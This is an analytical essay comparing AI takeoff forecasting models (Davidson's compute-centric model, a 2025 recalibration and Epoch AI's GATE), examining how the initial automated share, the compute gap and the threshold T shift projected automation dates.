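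Only a very small share would leave T at 1e36. If the rule of half an OOM per doubling also held below 1.25 percent, that share would be about 0.02 percent of tasks for the systems of late 2024. According to the recalibration, even 0.1 percent is implausible. That judgment seems reasonable for AI research, where people were already using these systems to write code, but it is much less obvious for the economy as a whole. At Davidson's rate of $500 billion for each percent, 0.02 percent of all cognitive tasks is worth about $10 billion a year, the bottom of the range he cited for the AI market in 2023.

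An error in the estimate of 1e27 cancels out in a calculation by hand. If the systems of late 2024 really had 3e27, the inferred T would also be three times as high, and the ratio between them would be the same. The error doesn't fully cancel in the interactive model, which calculates its own path for effective compute from 2022 onwards and compares it with the T the user types in.

### Why the three scenarios can't isolate the share

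The recalibration also presents an aggressive, a central and a conservative scenario, with full automation in 2026, 2027–28 and 2035. The often-quoted date of 2030 is the mean. Since the scenarios assume that AI could automate 10, 2.5 and 1 percent of AI research tasks, it would be easy to read the nine years between the first and the last as the effect of the initial share. But each scenario also changes the other inputs:

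| | Aggressive | Central | Conservative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of AI research tasks, late 2024 | 10% | 2.5% | 1% |
| Distance from 1 to 100% | 4.5 OOMs | 6 OOMs | 8 OOMs |
| Yearly growth in training compute | current pace | slows from 4-fold to 2.5-fold | slows from 4-fold to 1.5-fold |
| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | 3-fold | about 3-fold, slowing later | 1.5-fold |
| Full automation | 2026 | 2027–28 | 2035 |

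In the conservative scenario, T rises to 1e35, about 2.5 OOMs above the central value calculated from 1e27. The lower share accounts for about half an OOM of that increase and the longer curve for the other two. In the aggressive scenario, if all the distances on the curve shrink in proportion, T falls to about 2e30, roughly 2 OOMs below the central value. The higher share and the shorter curve contribute about equally. The shorter curve is a deliberate part of the recalibration, because lowering T that far through the share alone would require an implausibly high figure for current automation.

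With the distance held at 6 OOMs and growth at 12-fold a year, lowering the share from 10 percent to 1 percent would add about a year and a half, out of the nine years between the scenarios. At the slowest growth in the conservative scenario (1.5-fold a year for both compute and algorithms, or 2.25-fold together), the same change would add almost five years. The share's contribution to the nine-year gap therefore depends on the growth rate used.

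The scenarios also come from a different calculation. The recalibration uses spreadsheets because the interactive model proved awkward for fine adjustments. The spreadsheets leave out AI's help with research until about a year before full automation, and the recalibration then adds a large acceleration manually. In the aggressive scenario, this acceleration must account for much of the increase, since two years of 12-fold annual growth would take 1e27 only to about 1.4e29. The spreadsheets also track AI research tasks rather than all tasks, and in the interactive model AI automates research one to two years before everything else. The calculation by hand is therefore a better guide to the effect of the initial share than a comparison of the scenarios.

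### AI research as a stand-in for the economy

Davidson's T covers all cognitive tasks, whereas the 2.5 percent in the recalibration covers only AI research and development, a tiny part of them. If AI could readily automate 2.5 percent of *all* cognitive tasks, that would be worth about $1.25 trillion a year, which nobody was claiming for the systems of late 2024.

Whether this biases T depends on when AI research gets automated relative to other work. In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, a reviewer of Davidson's report gives arguments on both sides. AI research might be automated later than other work because it looks like a hard job that requires deep understanding and creativity. But it also involves a lot of coding, and a computer can sometimes check whether code is correct, which lets developers generate unlimited training data. Benchmarks make progress easy to measure. The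 work is almost purely cognitive, and few industries have more reason to reorganize their workflows around AI or are better placed to do it.

If AI research is automated earlier than most other work, the share of it that AI can do will be higher than the share for the economy, and using it in an economy-wide curve will make T too low. The possible size of this error can be estimated from Davidson's model, in which AI that can automate 6 percent of all tasks can automate about 20 percent of AI research tasks. If the same ratio held at lower levels, 2.5 percent of AI research would correspond to 0.75 percent of the economy. T would then be almost 0.9 OOMs higher, which would delay full automation by about ten months at 12-fold annual growth and by a little over two years at 2.5-fold. If the economy-wide share were 0.2 percent, or $100 billion a year, T would be about 10^34.3, and full automation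 would come 1.7 years later than in the central case at 12-fold growth.

In the recalibration, automating research matters most because, once AI can do all AI research, the model has effective compute jump by 6 or 7 orders of magnitude within a year. That is more than enough to make up for any shortfall in T, so full automation of the economy follows shortly after full automation of research, apart from the time it takes to build robots and hardware. The spreadsheet scenarios also leave out the smaller boost that AI gives to research before that point, and the author expects this omission to offset some of the head start that research has over other work.

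This is a reasonable defence of the date, provided the jump happens, but a weaker defence of T. It replaces the claim that 2e32 is enough to automate the economy with the claim that 2e32 is enough to automate AI research, which will then produce the remaining progress needed to automate the economy. The second claim depends on how much faster algorithms improve once AI does the research, and the initial share doesn't determine that. The defence also assumes that going from 2.5 percent to all of AI research takes the same proportional increase in compute as going from 2.5 percent to all of the economy. Davidson estimated the gap for economic tasks in general. The gap for AI research might be narrower, because the work is mostly done at a computer, or wider, if the last few percent consist of deciding what to work on.

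### The shape of the curve at low shares

The inference also depends on the lower part of the curve, which Davidson gave the least attention. He suspected that the gap captures most of what matters and that other curve shapes would change the results only somewhat. But his model took T as an input, so the lower part mainly affected when investment would speed up. When T is instead calculated from the lower part, any error there directly shifts the full-automation date.

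The recalibration, done by hand, uses a slightly different curve from the program's. It puts a system at 2.5 percent 5.5 OOMs below T and one at 10 percent 4.5 below. Joining the thresholds in the code with straight lines gives 5.7 and 4.9. As a result, the run with T at 2e32 doesn't reproduce the share used to derive that value. On the program's curve, that T implies that a system with 1e27 effective FLOP could automate about 6 percent of tasks, and one with 5e26 about 3.5 percent. The author noticed a related oddity in his updated run, where a system from 2025 can automate about 20 percent of AI research tasks. He attributes this jump to the shape of the curve and expected a smoother climb in practice.

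He thinks the shape makes little difference. He would have preferred a smoother relation between the share and the logarithm of effective compute, but when he tested one in a spreadsheet, it had only minor effects on the date. He kept Davidson's curve so that readers could compare the results. He is right for the two curves just described. To get 2.5 percent at 1e27 on the program's curve, T would have to be about 5e32 instead of 2e32, which adds less than half a year at 12-fold annual growth.

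Other curves make more of a difference. The next table holds the gap between 20 and 100 percent at 4 OOMs and changes only what happens below 20 percent:

| Curve below 20% | Distance to T at 1.25% | At 2.5% | At 10% | Effect of 1.25% versus 10%, at 12-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recalibration: half an OOM per doubling | 6.0 | 5.5 | 4.5 | 1.4 years |
| Program's thresholds, joined by straight lines | 5.9 | 5.7 | 4.9 | 11 months |
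| Same number of percentage points for every OOM, as above 20% in GATE | 4.9 | 4.9 | 4.5 | 5 months |
| Davidson's best guess: 4 OOMs from 1.25 to 20% | 8.0 | 7.0 | 5.0 | 2.8 years |

With a straight line, the initial share hardly matters, because raising it from 1.25 to 10 percent changes T by less than half an OOM. With the distance that Davidson considered most likely, the share matters twice as much as in the recalibration. T for a share of 2.5 percent also rises to 1e34, which delays full automation by 1.4 years at 12-fold growth and by almost four years at 2.5-fold. At a share of 2.5 percent and 12-fold growth, the choice among these curves moves the date by up to two years, more than changing the share from 1.25 to 10 percent does on the recalibration's curve.

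The last row deserves the most weight because it is the only one Davidson said he believed. He shortened the lower stretch so that the model could combine a low T with a wide gap without implying that AI was already doing a lot of work. The recalibration uses this shortened stretch, together with an estimate of how much work AI can do, to infer that T is low. Part of the drop in T therefore comes from an adjustment Davidson made for convenience. With his best guess instead, T would drop from 1e36 by 2 OOMs rather than almost 4.

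The reviewer of Davidson's report borrowed a metaphor from the roboticist Hans Moravec, in which all intellectual work is a landscape and AI capability is a rising tide. The area of each patch of land is the work's market value, and its height is how hard the work is for AI compared with people. The share of tasks that AI can do is the fraction of land already under water, and T is the height of the highest peak. We can learn about the lowlands by measuring the flooded area, but we can infer the height of the peak only if we already know the shape of the land in between. The reviewer thought that Davidson's evidence about this shape, in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, mostly set lower bounds and that Davidson should not have averaged it as if it gave estimates.

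An estimate of today's share therefore doesn't force T down. On the recalibration's curve, a system at 2.5 percent is 1.375 gaps below T (1.5 gaps for the whole curve, less an eighth of a gap for one doubling). If that system has 1e27 effective FLOP, then

log T = 27 + 1.375 × gap

With a gap of 4 OOMs, T comes to 10^32.5, as before. But one could equally keep T at 1e36 and solve for the gap, which comes to about 6.5 OOMs, well within the 1 to 8 that Davidson thought plausible. He did something similar when his random runs implied too much automation at the start, keeping T and redrawing the gap. The recalibration instead keeps the gap and changes only T. Someone who gave equal credence to the old and new values of T and averaged them on a logarithmic scale would get about 1e34. At 12-fold growth, that is reached more than a year and a half later than a T of 2e32, even though the view of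 what AI can do today is the same.

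## How much does early automation speed up later automation?

Early automation can bring full automation closer by speeding up AI research and drawing more money into computing. Both effects are strong in Davidson's model, but their strength depends mostly on what AI can do later rather than at the start. Raising the initial share of automated tasks from 5 to 10 percent speeds up research enough to bring full automation perhaps three months closer, and most of that gain disappears once the modeller adjusts the simulation to match today's pace of research. The initial share can matter more through Davidson's spending surge. The surge begins when a fixed share of tasks is automated, so a small difference in the initial share can shift the arrival date by a year or more.

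### Faster research

The *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* explains that Davidson's program contains three production functions, for goods and services, hardware research and software research. Each combines capital, human labour, computing power and a level of automation. The two research functions determine how efficient chips and algorithms will be in the next time step. AI that can do more research tasks therefore raises effective compute, which lets AI do more tasks, including more research.

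In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson guesses how much AI will be speeding up AI research by the time it can readily automate 20 percent of tasks in the whole economy. His conservative estimate is that AI will have automated 20 percent of the cognitive tasks in AI research, making progress about 1.3 times as fast. His more aggressive estimate is 40 percent and about 1.8 times. He gives a 15 percent chance that the effect is smaller than the conservative estimate and a 30 percent chance that it is larger than the aggressive one, and he calls the question a "massive uncertainty".

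The arithmetic behind such numbers is fairly simple. If AI takes over a fifth of the work, the same researchers can spend all their time on the other four fifths and get through 25 percent more of it. If AI takes over two fifths, they get through 67 percent more. Davidson's figures are slightly higher than this, and both lie close to a single curve:

pace of research ≈ (1 − automated share of research)^(−1.16)

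The curve is a fit to two guesses, so it can't be more reliable than they are, but it helps in comparing other shares:

| Share of AI research automated | Pace compared with no automation |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01 |
| 5% | 1.06 |
| 10% | 1.13 |
| 20% | 1.3 |
| 40% | 1.8 |
| 45% | 2.0 |

When the initial share is low, its exact value makes little difference. Research is about 6 percent faster if 10 percent of tasks are already automated than if 5 percent are. In the 2025 recalibration, effective compute grows 12-fold a year, and better algorithms account for a little under half of that growth, measured in orders of magnitude. Effective compute would therefore grow about 3 percent faster, which would shorten an eight-year wait by less than three months.

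The curve also shows that a developer could learn little about the initial share by timing its own progress. AI would have to automate about 45 percent of research to double the pace for a sustained period. A developer that looked for such a doubling and found none could rule out higher shares, but could not tell whether the share was 2 percent or 20 percent.

The feedback loop gets stronger as AI takes over more of the work. In Davidson's simulations, automation makes the time from 20 to 100 percent of tasks automated about 2.5 times shorter. The central run takes about four years, so it would take about ten without help from AI. Davidson expects effective compute to grow more than fivefold a year during this period, and thinks it could grow 100-fold.

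He also gives reasons the loop might be weaker. Laboratories need time to put new systems to work. Tasks that AI can't yet do would hold up the rest of the research. Doubling the number of researchers less than doubles progress, because people duplicate each other's work and some steps have to wait for others. All of these would reduce the benefit of both a higher initial share and later automation.

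Crediting the initial share with faster research raises another problem, because forecasters usually take today's growth rate from measurements that already include AI's help to researchers. Someone who believes that AI does 10 percent of the research now should conclude that people alone would be making slower progress, not that progress is about to exceed the measured rate. A higher initial share leaves less of the acceleration still to come. On the curve above, going from 5 to 40 percent automation makes research 1.7 times as fast as it is today, compared with 1.6 times when starting from 10 percent and 1.4 times when starting from 20 percent.

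The loop also has little effect on the gap between the dates of two forecasters who infer different values of T from today's share. Suppose one forecaster's T is half an OOM lower, and both expect research to accelerate in the same way as AI approaches T. The lower T removes half an OOM of growth from the early period, when compute is still growing at roughly today's pace. At 12-fold growth a year, that makes the date five to six months earlier. The gap stays about the same even if research speeds up dramatically near the end, because the acceleration brings both dates forward by about the same amount.

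The published runs of Davidson's model only partly fit this reasoning. At constant growth, the recalibration's lower T should bring the projected date forward by a little over nine years at the original pace and about three and a half years at the 12-fold pace. In the published runs, the dates moved by eight and six years respectively. The likely reason for the mismatch is that growth in the second pair of runs doesn't stay at 12-fold long enough to reach 1e36, so the last few orders of magnitude take longer than the first.

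### The spending surge

In Davidson's model, spending switches to faster growth at wake-up, when AI can do 6 percent of tasks, worth about $3 trillion a year, rather than rising smoothly with what AI can do. He expected a surge because research spending was small compared with the value of automation. When he wrote, the world spent about $100 billion a year on hardware research and $20 billion on AI software research, while 20 percent of tasks was worth $10 trillion a year.

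An earlier surge brings full automation forward by less than the surge itself moves. Suppose effective compute grows by half an OOM a year before wake-up and by a full OOM afterwards, and T is 6 OOMs away. If wake-up comes after two years, compute has covered 1 OOM by then and needs five more years for the rest, or seven in total. If wake-up comes on the first day, full automation takes six years. Moving wake-up by two years has moved full automation by one. In general, each year of earlier wake-up saves

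1 − (growth before wake-up / growth after wake-up)

years. If spending merely rises from 0.9 to 1 OOM of growth a year, the saving is about five weeks for each year.

If the initial share exceeds 6 percent, the surge starts when the simulation does, so it starts on the same day whether a run begins at 7 percent or 15 percent. If a run begins at 5 percent, the surge starts only once AI can do another 1 percent of the world's work. The curve in Davidson's program adds 5 percentage points over about 0.6 OOMs at this level, so that takes roughly 0.1 OOMs, or between one and four months depending on growth. The delay is much longer for a run that begins at 1 percent. The initial share therefore affects the timing of the surge most when it is well below the 6 percent trigger.

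Davidson's default settings put the 6 percent point at about 10^30.7 effective FLOP, more than 6 orders of magnitude above the largest training run of 2022, so the investment surge comes late. With the recalibration's T, the best systems of late 2024 are already at about the 6 percent point, so the simulated investment surge would begin immediately.

This risks counting the same surge in spending twice. The 12-fold growth rate comes from a period when developers were already rapidly enlarging their training runs. If a forecaster enters that rate as the growth before wake-up and also enters a T that triggers wake-up immediately, the program adds a second surge to the one already in the data. Investors respond to revenue, competitors and expectations rather than to a particular share of automated tasks, so spending may have surged while that share was still far below 6 percent. In that case,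 the forecaster should replace the trigger with measured spending, and the initial share would no longer affect the projection through the trigger.

### Output when tasks depend on each other

In *GATE*, early automation can speed up research only by making the economy richer or by giving the planner more reason to invest, because the share of tasks already automated doesn't enter the equations for research. In those equations, the growth of hardware and software efficiency depends on research spending raised to the power of 0.14 by default, so doubling the spending makes efficiency grow only about 10 percent faster. Growth also slows as efficiency approaches a ceiling. Epoch AI chose total spending as the input partly to avoid tracking human and AI researchers separately.

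How much richer depends on the tasks that AI can't do. A restaurant with ten times as many cooks doesn't serve ten times as many meals if it still has the same number of waiters. GATE treats all work in this way. It combines the labour on every task into a single labour input:

labour input = (sum over tasks of labour^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The parameter ρ is always negative (−0.65 by default), and a lower value means that tasks depend on each other more. GATE then combines the labour input with capital to get output.

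To see the most that a given share could contribute, suppose AI supplies unlimited labour for the automated share f. Since ρ is negative, unlimited labour raised to the power ρ is zero, and those tasks drop out of the sum. Let the L workers who used to be spread over all tasks move freely to the remaining 1 − f. Each of these tasks then gets L/(1 − f) workers, and

labour input = [(1 − f) × (L/(1 − f))^ρ]^(1/ρ) = L × (1 − f)^((1 − ρ)/ρ)

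With ρ = −1 the exponent is −2, so the labour input is L/(1 − f)². Half of this exponent comes from moving people to the remaining tasks, and the other half comes from the automated tasks no longer being bottlenecks. If workers could not move, only the second half would apply, and the labour input would be L/(1 − f).

Unlimited labour is a reasonable approximation for the easiest tasks. GATE starts with 10^28 FLOP a year for running AI. Replacing one worker on the hardest task in the first 20 percent of tasks takes about 6 × 10^16 FLOP a year, so the initial hardware could run about 160 billion digital workers on that task alone, compared with 3.6 billion people in the labour force.

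For ρ = −1, the formula gives the following results. The second row holds capital fixed and uses GATE's default, in which output is proportional to the labour input raised to the power 0.65.

| | Initial share 5% | Initial share 10% | Initial share 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour input, compared with no automation | 1.11 | 1.23 | 1.56 |
| Output, compared with no automation | 1.07 | 1.15 | 1.34 |
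| Share automated halfway up the automation curve | 52.5% | 55% | 60% |
| Labour input at that point, compared with the start | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The first two rows suggest that a higher initial share gives the simulated economy a head start. An economy with 20 percent of its tasks automated produces 25 percent more than one with 5 percent automated, and it could invest some of that extra output in chips and research.

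But the user also sets the world's initial output, $110 trillion by default, and GATE adjusts overall productivity to match it. If AI already does 20 percent of tasks, it accounts for more of the $110 trillion, so GATE sets overall productivity lower and keeps it there for the rest of the simulation. Both economies begin with the same output and the same amount to invest.

The last row shows that, in this simplified case, the share of tasks automated at the start doesn't affect how much later automation multiplies the labour input. For each level of compute, GATE's curve automates a fixed fraction of the work people were still doing at the start. Halfway up the curve, that fraction is half, so the unautomated share falls from 95 to 47.5 percent, from 90 to 45 or from 80 to 40. With ρ = −1, each halving multiplies the labour input by four. The initial share also cancels at every other point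 on the curve, and for any value of ρ.

This exact cancellation requires unlimited AI labour on every automated task. In the full model, computing power is scarce, so calibrating to today's output removes only part of the effect. Hard tasks need far more computation than easy ones, and at a given point on the curve, the model run with the higher initial share has automated slightly harder tasks. The rest of the effect must come through the value of running AI.

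### Why GATE invests before automation pays

According to Epoch AI's description of its parameters, computing power for running AI has economic value at the start of the simulation if the initial share of automated tasks is above zero. Otherwise, it has no productive use until training compute reaches the level where automation begins to rise.

The value of that work can also be calculated from GATE's published equations, assuming compute is divided among tasks in the most productive way. With the defaults, including ρ = −0.65, the world's initial computing power for running AI would earn about $4.5 billion a year at an initial share of 5 percent, $23 billion at 10 percent and $190 billion at 20 percent, if each unit earned what one more unit would add to output. Going from 5 to 20 percent therefore multiplies the immediate return to computing about 40 times.

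However, the return on extra computing power soon runs out, because AI labour on the easiest tasks is already plentiful and other tasks limit output. Using ten times as much computing power on the same tasks would cut its total earnings to about a fifth. Much more hardware is worth buying only if AI becomes able to do new tasks.

GATE's planner accounts for those tasks in advance. In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Epoch AI reports that the planner's best investment in AI for 2025 is $25 trillion, or 24 percent of world output. Epoch AI attributes this to the potential gain from full automation, which would let AI do the work that the world pays workers about $50 trillion a year to do. By comparison, computing could earn only $190 billion even at an initial share of 20 percent. The planner invests because of where the automation curve ends, which is the same for every initial share.

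A less well-informed planner might pay more attention to early automation. GATE has an optional setting in which the planner doesn't know whether AI will ever be able to do every task. In one of Epoch AI's runs, the planner sees a 50 percent chance that automation will stop at 30 percent of tasks, and learns the truth only when AI passes that point. This uncertainty, combined with another setting that makes research look less rewarding, lowers initial investment from 24 to around 15 percent of output. With GATE's default curve and 12-fold annual growth, raising the initial share from 5 to 10 percent would bring the discovery forward by almost three months, and raising it to 20 percent would bring it forward by about nine months. Any further investment prompted by the discovery would come earlier by the same amount.

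Even then, if early automation raised investment, the amount of new hardware available for the next training run would rise by a smaller percentage. In GATE, hardware costs more the faster the planner tries to add it, because chip factories take around two years to build and depend on equipment that few suppliers can make. With the default settings, adding as much hardware in one year as the world already has costs ten times the normal price. Doubling that spending would increase the amount of new hardware by only 28 percent.

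### Large growth from modest automation

The weak effect of the initial share is consistent with Epoch AI's finding that world output could grow by more than 20 percent a year once AI has automated 30 percent of tasks. Both follow from the same production function, in which growth depends on how quickly the automated share is rising. With the default ρ, unlimited AI labour and fixed capital, raising the automated share from 20 to 30 percent increases output by about 25 percent. If this happens within a year, output grows by about 25 percent that year. An economy in which AI had been doing 30 percent of the work for decades would get no further growth from that automation.

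Epoch AI was surprised by how early the acceleration began, although "explosive" growth, which it defines as more than 30 percent a year, required AI to automate some 50 to 70 percent of tasks. It also considered the default run far too aggressive and called its projection of 23 percent output growth in 2027 extremely unlikely.

To make the model more conservative, Epoch AI turned on three optional settings at once. One makes the planner underestimate the value of research, another adds the uncertainty described above, and the third prevents workers from moving to tasks that AI can't do. With all three on, growth was still 12 percent a year when AI had automated 40 percent of tasks, and it became explosive around full automation. With only the third setting on, going from 20 to 30 percent automation in the simplified calculation raises output by 14 percent instead of 25.

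Bottlenecks outside the labour market could hold growth back further. According to a technical note by Coefficient Giving, machines that help produce more machines make a very large acceleration possible, but its size also depends on how much people invest, how fast machines wear out and whether land, energy or materials run short. GATE can include a resource of this kind, but its default weight is zero. At the highest weight GATE allows, the 25 percent gain falls to about 13 percent.

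Davidson's model is stricter in this respect. According to the *Takeoff speeds report*, even infinite cognitive labour would raise output only about fourfold if physical capital and technology stayed the same. That limits how much early automation can speed up later automation by making the economy richer. It need not limit the research loop as much, because software research needs fewer buildings and machines than the economy as a whole.

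A reviewer whose comments Epoch AI published questioned several assumptions behind GATE's feedback. The reviewer called GATE's treatment of adjustment costs controversial, wanted the paper to explain why it used those formulas, and doubted that ρ would stay constant. AI that does routine work may at first make experienced staff more valuable, and later replace or supervise them. In the first phase, early automation would raise output by more than GATE's fixed ρ implies, and in the second, the remaining human tasks would hold output back less.

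Epoch AI acknowledges opposing objections to GATE. Sceptics point out that it omits the slow spread of new technology, the robots needed for manual work and the market power of AI companies. Some AI researchers object that it rules out a rapid loop in which AI improves its own software without much growth in hardware or the economy. GATE could reproduce such a loop only if the whole economy also grew at absurd rates, such as more than 1,000 percent a year. The second objection matters more for the effect of the initial share, because it concerns the one feedback that Davidson's model has and GATE lacks. If GATE let AI do research, a higher initial share could speed up progress directly, but only to the extent that the modeller had not already counted that help in the measured growth of 2025.

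## Does the compute gap matter more than the initial share?

Over the ranges that modellers have proposed, the compute gap moves the projected dates two to four times as far as the initial share does. The share matters more only for the 20 percent date, and only when the forecaster infers T from what AI can do today. The gap is also easier to misread, because a larger gap brings full automation closer if T is a separate input but pushes it further away if the forecaster infers T from today's share.

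### Both inputs over their stated ranges

The table converts every change to years at 12-fold annual growth in effective compute (1.08 OOMs a year) and counts only direct effects.

| Where T comes from | Input changed | 20% date | Full-automation date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input (GATE) | Initial share, 5% to 19% | 10 months earlier | no change |
| Separate input (GATE) | Gap fraction, 0.4 to 0.8 | 3.6 years earlier | no change |
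| Separate input (GATE) | T, 10^33 to 10^41 | 3.8 years later | 7.4 years later |
| Inferred from today's share | Share, 1% to 10% | 1.5 years earlier | 1.5 years earlier |
| Inferred from today's share | Distance from 1% to 100%, 4.5 to 8 OOMs | 10 months later | 3.0 years later |

The first three rows leave GATE's other settings at their defaults. With an initial share of 10 percent, raising the gap fraction from 0.4 to 0.8 widens the gap from 4.3 to 8.6 OOMs, which lowers the 20 percent threshold from about 10^32.7 to 10^28.8. The row for the initial share stops at 19 percent because a run that starts at 20 percent has already reached the milestone on its first day. Raising T by 8 OOMs raises the 20 percent threshold by only about 4 OOMs, because GATE sets the gap as a fraction of the distance to T.

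The last two rows use the 2025 recalibration's method and the ranges from its three scenarios, starting from 1e27 effective FLOP in late 2024. With a share of 2.5 percent, lengthening the distance from 4.5 to 8 OOMs raises T by 3.2 OOMs, from 10^31.1 to 10^34.3. The longer distance has much less effect on the 20 percent date, because the three doublings from 2.5 to 20 percent together take up only a quarter of the whole distance. A higher share today puts existing systems further along the curve and brings every later milestone closer by the same amount.

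If effective compute grew by half an OOM a year, every entry would be about 2.2 times as large, but their order would stay the same.

The comparison depends on whose ranges one uses. On the recalibration's curve, the distance from 1 to 100 percent is 1.5 times the gap, so a distance of 4.5 to 8 OOMs corresponds to a gap of 3 to 5.3 OOMs. Davidson considered gaps from about 1 to 8 OOMs plausible. Over that wider range, the inferred T runs from 10^28.4 to 10^38, and the full-automation date moves by almost nine years. The lowest values already look wrong, since a gap of 1 OOM, a share of 2.5 percent and 12-fold growth would have put full automation in the spring of 2026. The range for the share could also be wider, but even raising the share from 0.25 to 15 percent, a factor of 60, moves the date by only 2.7 years.

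Each input also changes how much the others matter. Moving GATE's gap fraction from 0.4 to 0.8 shifts the 20 percent date by 2.4 years if T is 10^33 and by five years if T is 10^41. When the forecaster infers T, raising today's share from 1 to 10 percent brings full automation forward by a little over a year if the gap is 4.5 OOMs and by two years if it is 8. The initial share therefore matters more to a forecaster who assumes a wide gap.

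### Why a larger gap can bring full automation closer or push it away

If T is fixed, a larger gap means that AI needs less training to do the first fifth of cognitive work. It then starts helping with research and attracting investment earlier, so full automation comes sooner even though the hardest tasks are no easier. Davidson reports in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* that, in his model, narrowing the gap enough to shorten the interval from 20 to 100 percent automation by two years delays full automation by three years.

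The date for 20 percent automation moves even more than the date for full automation. In the original central run, AI reaches 20 percent around 2036 and 100 percent around 2040. Under this trade-off, shortening that gap from four years to two would put full automation around 2043 and 20 percent around 2041, which is three and five years later, respectively, than in the original run.

A much simpler model gives the same exchange rate. In it, effective compute grows by 0.5 OOMs a year until AI can do 20 percent of tasks, and 2.5 times as fast (1.25 OOMs a year) after that. The factor of 2.5 is Davidson's figure for how much automation shortens the interval. If the gap narrows by 1 OOM, compute grows through that OOM at the slower rate, which takes 2 years instead of 0.8. The interval gets 0.8 years shorter and full automation comes 1.2 years later, a ratio of two to three.

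The exact match is partly luck, because growth in the real model speeds up gradually, starting before 20 percent. But the calculation does show that the trade-off depends on how much automation speeds up growth. If automation made growth only 1.5 times as fast, a two-year cut in the interval would delay full automation by one year. If automation didn't affect growth, the gap would have no effect on the full-automation date. In GATE, where AI does no research, a larger gap could bring full automation forward only by changing investment, so the effect should be weaker than in Davidson's model.

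If the forecaster infers T from a share of 2.5 percent today, the recalibration's curve places today's system below T by 1.375 times the gap. Widening the gap by 1 OOM therefore adds 1.375 OOMs to the distance to T, with 0.375 before the 20 percent threshold and 1 after it. At the same two speeds, this delays full automation by about a year and a half.

The next table applies the simple model to both cases, counting years to full automation from late 2024:

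| Gap | T fixed at 1e36 | T inferred from a share of 2.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 OOMs | 15.6 | 3.1 |
| 4 OOMs | 13.2 | 6.2 |
| 6.5 OOMs | 10.2 | 10.1 |
| 8 OOMs | 8.4 | 12.4 |

The columns agree at about 6.5 OOMs because a T of 1e36 and a share of 2.5 percent are compatible at that gap. In the other rows, a forecaster who keeps T at 1e36 must assume a different share for today's AI. On this curve, a gap of 4 OOMs implies that the systems of late 2024 could do about 0.02 percent of tasks, and a gap of 8 OOMs implies 10 percent. So a forecaster who widens the gap and keeps T fixed is also raising the estimate of what AI can already do, perhaps without noticing. That higher estimate explains much of why the date gets earlier.

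The two-for-three result also assumes that whatever makes the gap wide affects nothing else. If the gap is wide because organisations struggle to hand their harder tasks to AI, then AI laboratories would probably have some of the same trouble, and AI would speed up research less than the model predicts. In Davidson's program, full automation comes later instead of earlier if the gap is widened from 4 to 7 OOMs, research tasks are also made to depend more on each other, and the credit for longer thinking time is removed.

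This counterexample is weaker than it looks, since removing the credit for thinking time delays full automation by about five years on its own. The general objection is still a good one, because the trade-off describes the effect of changing one setting in a program, while a discovery about the real world would usually change several at once. Davidson's defence is that he states the result only for a fixed T. Overall, he expects early transitions to tend to be fast, because if full automation is easy to reach, AI should get there early and cross the gap quickly.

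### Why share, gap and T can't all be chosen freely

Once a forecaster accepts an automation curve and an estimate of current effective compute, choosing any two of today's share, the gap and T determines the third. On the recalibration's curve, for shares between 1.25 and 20 percent,

log T = log C + gap × [1.5 − 0.125 × log₂(share / 1.25%)]

where C is the effective compute of the best existing systems. With C at 1e27, the combinations of T and gap imply these shares for late 2024:

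| T | Gap of 2 OOMs | Gap of 4 OOMs | Gap of 6 OOMs | Gap of 8 OOMs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1e30 | 1.25% | over 20% | over 20% | over 20% |
| 1e33 | under 1.25% | 1.25% | 20% | over 20% |
| 1e36 | under 1.25% | under 1.25% | 1.25% | 10% |
| 1e39 | under 1.25% | under 1.25% | under 1.25% | 1.25% |

The values in the upper right of the table are inconsistent with the view that AI could do well under 20 percent of tasks in 2024, and those in the lower left imply that it could do almost none. The plausible combinations lie along the diagonal, where a higher T goes with a wider compute gap.

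The constraint also affects how far one input can be traded against another. Suppose someone starts with a share of 2.5 percent and a gap of 4 OOMs, then decides that the distance from 1 to 100 percent is 7 OOMs instead of 6. To keep T the same, they would have to raise their estimate of today's share to about 7.4 percent, so a modest change in the estimated gap offsets a threefold change in the share.

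Davidson used the constraint mainly to limit the gap. Since he judged that AI would still fall short of 20 percent at 1e27, the gap can be at most 3 OOMs if T is 1e30. His best guess for the gap in the *Takeoff speeds report* is 4 OOMs before taking T into account, 2 to 3 if T is 1e30, and 5 to 6 if T is 1e38 or more.

Under these conditional guesses, raising T from 1e30 to 1e38 adds 8 OOMs to the requirement for full automation but also widens the gap by about 3, so the 20 percent threshold rises by only about 5. A low T therefore makes the transition both earlier and more abrupt. Davidson gave a 25 percent chance that going from 20 to 100 percent would take less than a year, and a 50 percent chance that it would take less than three years. With a median T of about 1e31, those chances rise to 40 and 70 percent.

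The same reasoning led Davidson to conclude that the interval won't exceed ten years unless full automation is very hard. He found it difficult to get a longer interval from his model without a T of at least 1e38. That seems right for the model, but it counts only computation and algorithms and, as he acknowledges, leaves out data and training environments. If AI ran short of good data for the harder tasks, progress could stall between 20 and 100 percent for many years even if T, measured in computation, was modest.

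GATE doesn't enforce this constraint, since users can set any initial share alongside any T and any permitted gap. A gap fraction below 1 keeps the start of the rise above the largest existing training run, but it doesn't limit how much AI can already do before the rise begins.

### What the published tests measured

Nobody appears to have published a test that directly compares the compute gap with the initial share. The tests of Davidson's model couldn't have made this comparison, because the model has no setting for the initial share.

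There are three such tests. Section 7 of the *Takeoff speeds report* is a sensitivity analysis, which varies one input at a time, keeps the rest at their default values, and records the effect on the arrival date and on several measures of how fast the transition is. Epoch AI added a "parameter importance analysis" to the online version, and describes it as a superficial sensitivity analysis. The third test is the set of 10,000 runs, in which all the inputs vary together. The *Monte Carlo analysis* gives these results:

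| Percentile | 20% date | Full-automation date | Years from 20% to 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10th | 2027.7 | 2029.6 | 0.8 |
| 20th | 2030.0 | 2032.7 | 1.2 |
| 50th | 2038.3 | 2043.3 | 2.9 |
| 80th | 2058.8 | 2070.3 | 7.6 |
| 90th | 2088.2 | 2100 or later | 12.5 |

Each column ranks the runs separately, so a row doesn't describe any single run. This is why the median interval is 2.9 years even though the two median dates are five years apart.

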